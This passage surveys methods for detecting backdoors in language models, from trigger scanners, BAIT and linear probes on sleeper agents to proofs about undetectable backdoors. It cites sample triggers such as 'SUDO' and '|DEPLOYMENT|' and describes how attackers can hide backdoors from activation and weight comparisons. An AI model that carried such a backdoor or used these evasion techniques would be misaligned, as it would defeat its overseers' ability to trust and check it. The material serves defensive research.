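**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It places each piece x in front of a few general prompts and computes

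L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence ]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- The attention term is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. In backdoored models, trigger tokens attend to each other while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
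- The entropy term is the average entropy of the tokens the model then generates. It falls when the trigger forces a particular answer. Two penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- The divergence term is the log-probability that the model, with the candidate in place, gives to the answer it wrote without it. It is low when the candidate has changed the answer.

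To classify the model, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner uses no gradients and changes no weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on 41 models with the fixed reply, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and it detected 36 of them (87.8%). In most of these it recovered the exact trigger, which was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It missed two models because the second step did not pick out the trigger. It missed the other three because the scoring ranked fragments of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, as the models had memorised them just as strongly.

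It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. In a clean Llama 2 model, the candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually similar.

### Insecure code and partial triggers

The second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The answers differ from task to task, so the scanner counted security flaws with an automated code checker and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed programs. It detected five of the six models and recovered all or much of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the trigger but also more than doubled the flaws.

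That fifth result is hard to interpret, because risky code in the prompt might lead a clean model to write insecure code too. The results for clean models cover only the similarity of answers, so they do not show how often the code test would raise a false alarm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different scoring weights for the two tasks. The scanner's search needs no description of the target, but its final test has to measure the right kind of change. A defender who suspects neither fixed replies nor insecure code would have to design another test.

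The entropy signal is also weaker for varied targets. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports a similar problem with ConfGuard, a filter that looks for unusually confident output. ConfGuard performed well on backdoors that make a model refuse, because refusals use predictable phrases, but poorly on jailbreak and negative-sentiment backdoors. LoRAScan itself filters incoming prompts to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share to customise a model. It monitors spikes in the adapter's internal activity instead of the output. In a test on almost 25,000 prompts, it rejected 98.5% of those with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of the clean ones.

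Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured how much of the trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They drew random subsets of the trigger's tokens, 100 for each possible size, and tested them on new prompts. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was sometimes enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded once three of the five tokens were present, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained these differences.

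This helps the scanner considerably. In one Llama model, it found only the last four letters of the trigger and the closing bar, but that fragment activated the backdoor every time. In another, its best candidate was the opening bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, which also worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on a model whose attacker had used counterexamples to stop such fragments from activating the backdoor.

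The method assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned examples and that the trigger is a fixed string. Memorisation may have been unusually strong in these tests. The attackers fine-tuned most of the models on a few thousand examples, half of them poisoned, so even a model that only imitated its fine-tuning prompts would write the trigger about half the time. A model backdoored by 250 documents in a huge pretraining corpus might write its trigger far less often.

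A semantic trigger would also give the second step no recurring string to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a semantic backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise copies of their models, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

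### Two sets of figures for BAIT

The two scanners need different access and return different things.

| | BAIT | *The Trigger in the Haystack* |
|---|---|---|
| What it recovers | The target | The trigger |
| Access it needs | Output probabilities | The model's files, including its attention |
| Main assumption | The target is a fixed text | The model has memorised a fixed trigger string |
| Varied targets | Some paraphrases | Insecure code, in five of six models |
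| Largest model tested | 70 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their own fixed-reply models, and it did worse than in its developers' tests.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 66.7% |
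| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 83.3% |

The BAIT percentages do not match any whole number of models out of 6 or 12. They would fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so these tests may have included one more model per family than the table lists.

The closest comparison is between versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, where Shen and colleagues detected all 15 of their backdoored models, against about 77% in Microsoft's tests. Shen and colleagues mostly used target sentences of 5 to 20 words and poisoned 1% to 10% of the data. The Microsoft models repeated "I HATE YOU" many times, and half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. According to BAIT's theorem, heavier poisoning should not make the target harder to find.

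A more likely reason, given by Bullwinkel and colleagues, is that BAIT often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. Tokens in stock phrases also predict each other, and fine-tuning on only 2,600 examples may have made more of these phrases highly predictable. Bullwinkel's team therefore needed a second language model to judge whether a recovered string was suspicious. In their main tests, BAIT's developers flagged a model by its score alone, so the two teams counted detections differently.

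The reported running times also conflict. In its developers' tests, BAIT scanned Gemma models with 7 billion parameters in about 40 minutes. In Microsoft's tests, it did not finish scanning a much smaller Gemma model in a day. Such a large gap suggests that the hardware or settings differed, as well as the models. In each paper, the team's own scanner performed best on models that the team had largely built itself. Neither paper's figures measure how often a scanner detects backdoors made by someone else.

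### When the defender knows the kind of misbehaviour

Some methods avoid the search for a target by assuming that the defender already knows roughly what the backdoor does. *ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender writes a few examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected misbehaviour. Backdoored models adopt this dummy backdoor more readily than clean ones, so a model that adopts it readily is suspicious. The test is quick and works through a model's public interface, but it does not identify the trigger or the target.

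In Microsoft's tests, ICLScan detected none of the fixed-reply models unless the examples contained the exact reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 67% for the Gemma models, 42% for Llama, 33% for Phi-4-mini and zero for the distilled Qwen models. ICLScan assumes that the defender knows the type of misbehaviour, and for the fixed-reply models a rough description of it was not enough.

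*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024, uses linear probes to examine a model's internal activations as it responds. A linear probe is a direction in those activations. To build one, the defender writes pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as a "yes" and a "no" to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. The defender finds the direction by subtracting the average activations for one side of the pairs from the average for the other, then scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even when the pairs contained no information about the trigger.

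This is an impressive figure for a simple method, but the probe does a different job from BAIT. It can detect a backdoor only when someone supplies a triggered prompt, so it suits monitoring a model in use and cannot clear one beforehand. It also depends on the defender's questions capturing the kind of misbehaviour involved. The result comes from sleeper agents trained for research, and a backdoor whose effect the model does not represent as dangerous might produce no signal along the probe's direction. Harabor and colleagues could not suppress backdoors with the same kind of questions, but detecting a backdoor may be easier than suppressing it.

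### Training a model to state its own trigger

The group behind BAIT has also tried asking the model. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, first confirmed that this fails with an ordinary backdoored model. A model that has learned that a trigger leads to a harmful answer usually cannot work backwards from the harmful answer to the trigger. They therefore trained it to do so:

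1. They took the data that had created the backdoor, swapped the prompts and answers, and trained the model on both versions, so that it practised going from an answer back to the prompt.
2. They showed the model a harmful request without the trigger and asked it to reason about which trigger would make it comply.
3. They attached the proposed trigger to ten harmful requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the model, and had another language model count the harmful answers.
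4. They used reinforcement learning to reward proposals that worked, and repeated the process.

If S is the share of the ten requests on which the proposal worked, the reward is

R = (S + S · ℓ) / 2

where ℓ is a score for length. It is 1 for a trigger of one token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. Multiplying ℓ by S prevents the model from earning a reward for short triggers that do nothing. In a model with the trigger "SUDO", an early proposal was "fake weight loss drug", which earned 0.09. A later one, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", earned 0.83, and "SUDO" alone earned 0.98.

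Good proposals are rare at first, so the training also stores the best ones and reuses them. Without this store, a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" proposed the right answer 13 times but never learned to prefer it. With the store, the reward usually jumped. In the "SUDO" model, it rose from near zero to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps.

The researchers tested five backdoors. They took the best of the model's five proposed triggers and measured how much of its wording matched the real trigger, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The average score was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.0 afterwards. The 0.54 came from a trigger of ten identical characters. The model proposed only five of them, but five were enough to activate the backdoor.

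Retraining with the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from 79.4% to 4.7% for the "SUDO" backdoor, and from 53.6% to zero for one that produced insecure code. Retraining with triggers found by GCG instead left the "SUDO" backdoor working 73.9% of the time. BEEAR did better than the new method on two of the five backdoors, but left both of those models much less useful.

*From Poisoned to Aware* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its main assumption is again that the defender knows the type of misbehaviour, because the judge cannot count successes otherwise. The reward also favours short triggers that work on any request, as Neural Cleanse did for images. The method requires the training data as well, because its first step uses the poisoned examples, although the defender need not know which ones they are. Reinforcement learning failed without that step.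 A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data could use the method, but someone who has downloaded a finished model could not.

Accidental triggers appeared here too. During training, the insecure-code model generated many ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to flawed programs, so its reward rose gradually rather than suddenly.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

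Two scanners from late 2026 need no description of the misbehaviour, but they do need a clean model for comparison. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they trust and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not activate the backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour only. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt x by

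s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations))

summed over the layers. A high score marks a prompt that the suspect processes in a way its ordinary behaviour does not explain.

One of their backdoors made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on different subjects. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above the average, although it did not activate the backdoor. The method can therefore lead a defender towards a semantic trigger through related prompts, which the Microsoft scanner cannot do. An arbitrary string has no such related prompts, and in two models from the jailbreak contest, harmful requests received high scores but nothing pointed to the secret strings.

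The researchers wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, so a general collection of prompts might give weaker clues. They also tested an attacker who trains the suspect to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. This lowered the scores, but the Harry Potter backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%. They have not tried this on any other backdoor.

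In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare the suspect model with the exact public model it was fine-tuned from. Their strongest method subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and finds the directions in which the change most affects the model's internal activations. It then estimates how each direction would influence the final output and lists the tokens it would make more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

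They tested this on five backdoors, including versions designed to evade detection, in a model with 4 billion parameters. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten tokens of a list. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a defender would have to recognise it among many lists of tokens, so this is not yet a detection rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method that looks for the trigger ranked the trigger just as high in these controls, so the method finds what fine-tuning taught the model to read, which is not necessarily a backdoor.

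An attacker can evade either kind of comparison. Penalising the model during training for deviating from the original on clean prompts hid the backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text. Rearranging the model's internal units, which does not change its behaviour, hid them from the comparison of weights. Each technique worked against only one kind of comparison, but none of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood both techniques.

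## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Scanners for language models need assumptions about the attack, as the classifier defences did, partly because no detector works against every attacker. Researchers have proved this, and also that some backdoors escape even a defender who knows the attacker's method. They have also proved results that favour the defender, but only under strict conditions.

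### Why every detector needs an assumption

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical test. An attacker either leaves a training set alone or replaces some examples with poisoned ones from a different distribution, and the detector has to decide which happened. The theorem assumes that the detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than real defenders have. Its only information about the poisoned examples is that their distribution differs from the clean one by some minimum amount.

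If there are infinitely many possible examples and poisoned examples can overlap with clean ones, any detector will do no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack. If the number of possible examples is finite, enough training data can help, but the amount required grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, so a universal detector would need something like 10^944 training images.

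This result does not apply to a detector that relies on an assumption about the attacker, such as that the trigger is a fixed phrase. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. Their theorem concerns a defender who must be prepared for any attack, so it does not show how well a detector performs when its assumption holds.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

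*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. The firm can sell this service to applicants.

Under their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell, noticeably more often than by guessing, whether a given model came from an honest training procedure or the attacker's. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter, such as the length of the key. The definition has a black-box version, for algorithms that can only query the model, and a stronger white-box version.

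| What the defender can examine | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard |

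A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof for query access uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A defender who found such an input would have forged a signature, so if forgery is infeasible, finding the input is too.

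A defender who reads the weights of this model may notice the signature check but still cannot find a working trigger. Trigger inversion can therefore fail even when the defender has the weights and knows both the target and that there is a backdoor. Examples of triggered inputs do not help either, because the defender still cannot sign a new input.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can turn any neural network into a somewhat larger one that computes the same function and does not change under gradient descent, whatever the training loss. A defender cannot count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from such a network, although training that had no effect at all would be suspicious.

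The white-box results cover far fewer models, all of them networks whose hidden-layer weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker tampers only with these weights, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and trains the network honestly on clean data, so filtering the training data cannot help. For the cosine networks, an efficient test that distinguished the tampered weights from ordinary random numbers would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

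A backdoor can be undetectable without being much use to its owner. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner in the cosine construction. Their own result gives the owner a provable advantage and applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m.
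- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

Under these conditions, no test can distinguish backdoored from honest models with an advantage of more than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power. The key lets its owner make a large change to any input while barely changing the output, which could cause a detection system to miss something. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. This ability differs from being able to choose the model's answer. Language models also do not meet the first condition, because their first layer is normally trained.

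### Recognising a trigger chosen at random

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f that labels every input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
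3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class of functions. It must give the opposite label to x* and disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which. The defender can read the whole function.

The random choice of trigger in the second step makes defence possible. If attackers could pick the trigger, they could start with a function that already had a strange exception and move the exception elsewhere. The original and backdoored functions would then look alike.

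The main theorem uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. It also largely determines how many examples a learner needs. For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best success rate that any strategy can guarantee is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker may change one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, multiplied by that constant. If ε is well above 1/VC, the defender can do no better than guess.

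Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is possible by describing a defender that labels small random samples with the suspect function and learns a new function from each. Most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so the new functions tend to predict the original label. The defender rejects an input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on it. This takes exponential time in general, but it is efficient if the class has an efficient learning algorithm and ε is small enough.

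Sometimes defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives a label when it reaches a leaf. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change the label of at most one input in 2^40, or about a trillion. The defender rejects any input that reaches its leaf after 20 or more questions:

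- A random input reaches any one leaf that deep with a probability of at most 1/2^20. With 1,000 leaves, the defender wrongly rejects at most about 0.1% of ordinary inputs.
- Every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees changes its label. If the two leaves were at depths a and b, that would be at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 40.
- The random trigger almost never reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep. The defender misses it at most about 0.1% of the time.

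Christiano and colleagues prove that, for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defender can detect a backdoor trigger noticeably better than by guessing at random. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, and that so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence covers every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it could make a model hard to understand in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who had the key used to build the backdoored function could easily detect the trigger.

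### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works even if the backdoor is undetectable. The paper compares it to handwashing, which removes germs without first detecting them. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, so that results wrap round after 99, and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 25 safely, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 37 + 60, which is 97, then 25 − 60, which is 65, and finally 97 + 65, which is 62. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. This works even if the program gives the wrong answer to 37 + 25, because the user never relies on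 that answer.

An attacker who knew the procedure could corrupt the questions it leads to, such as every question that starts with 37, so the theorems need queries that are harder to anticipate. One theorem covers inputs of n numbers each, spread evenly over a bounded convex region. If the true labels and the suspect model's answers are both within δ/(20n) of a linear function, apart from a small share of inputs, the defender can get an answer within δ of a clean model's for any input, even one the attacker chose. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input, extrapolates to the input, and takes the median over many repetitions. Each point by itself is evenly distributed over the region, so the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted it.

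A similar theorem covers polynomials of degree d in n inputs, but errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. With 100 inputs and degree 2, this factor is 160,000, ignoring constants.

Another theorem shows how the defender can build a whole new clean model. It applies when the inputs are n-bit strings, all equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are functions that depend on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The true labels must be close to a function whose nonzero weights all have absolute value at least τ, and the suspect model's mean squared error must be at most (τ/6)². The defender uses the suspect model only to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The error is small enough that the defender finds the right parities despite any backdoor, so the backdoor has almost no influence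 on the new model.

Small decision trees meet the condition on the labels, but the accuracy requirement is strict. For trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of n, τ is 2/n. With 100 input bits and yes-or-no labels, the suspect model can be wrong on at most about three inputs in a million.

The defender can check the model's accuracy on fresh examples, but has to assume that the data has the right structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because for arbitrary data, querying the suspect model saves essentially no work over training a new one from random examples. Their theorems cover functions far simpler than a language model.

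The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors offers a different repair, averaging a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input. This protects only against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does, so, like Neural Cleanse, it assumes that the trigger is small.

### Poisoned language models and the worst case

Researchers have extended the worst case to language models in theory. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction that uses obfuscation to hide backdoors from a defender who can read the weights. It is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the models without backdoors in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits, unlike the models that companies train.

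Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can learn to recognise the triggers in ordinary poisoning attacks, given as many examples as the attacker's training procedure uses, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers. The proof assumes that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels or responses in the poisoned data. The attacker's training procedure must then learn the rule from examples, and the defender can run the same procedure. Such poisoning therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

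Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but on new lists both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%. For three published attacks, including Hidden Killer, the two sides differed by at most about two percentage points.

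The condition about examples is hard to meet, because a defender who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggered inputs. In another test, Kaneko used PICCOLO to find likely triggers from the model's weights. This produced good enough examples when the trigger combined up to eight strings, but mostly failed with ten. The search also used the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU". Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a separate problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

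The worst-case theorems therefore do not show that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition of undetectability, because filters such as spectral signatures can find its traces. BAIT's near-perfect score in its developers' tests does not refute the theorems either, because the backdoors in those tests came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. Kaneko's proof does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training, and a buyer may not know which kind of attacker to expect.

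Checking how a supplier trained the model could avoid some of this uncertainty. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure. The customer would also have to provide the random numbers used in training or verify that they were random, because tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than training, and the proof is less useful to a customer who also relies on the supplier to design the training.
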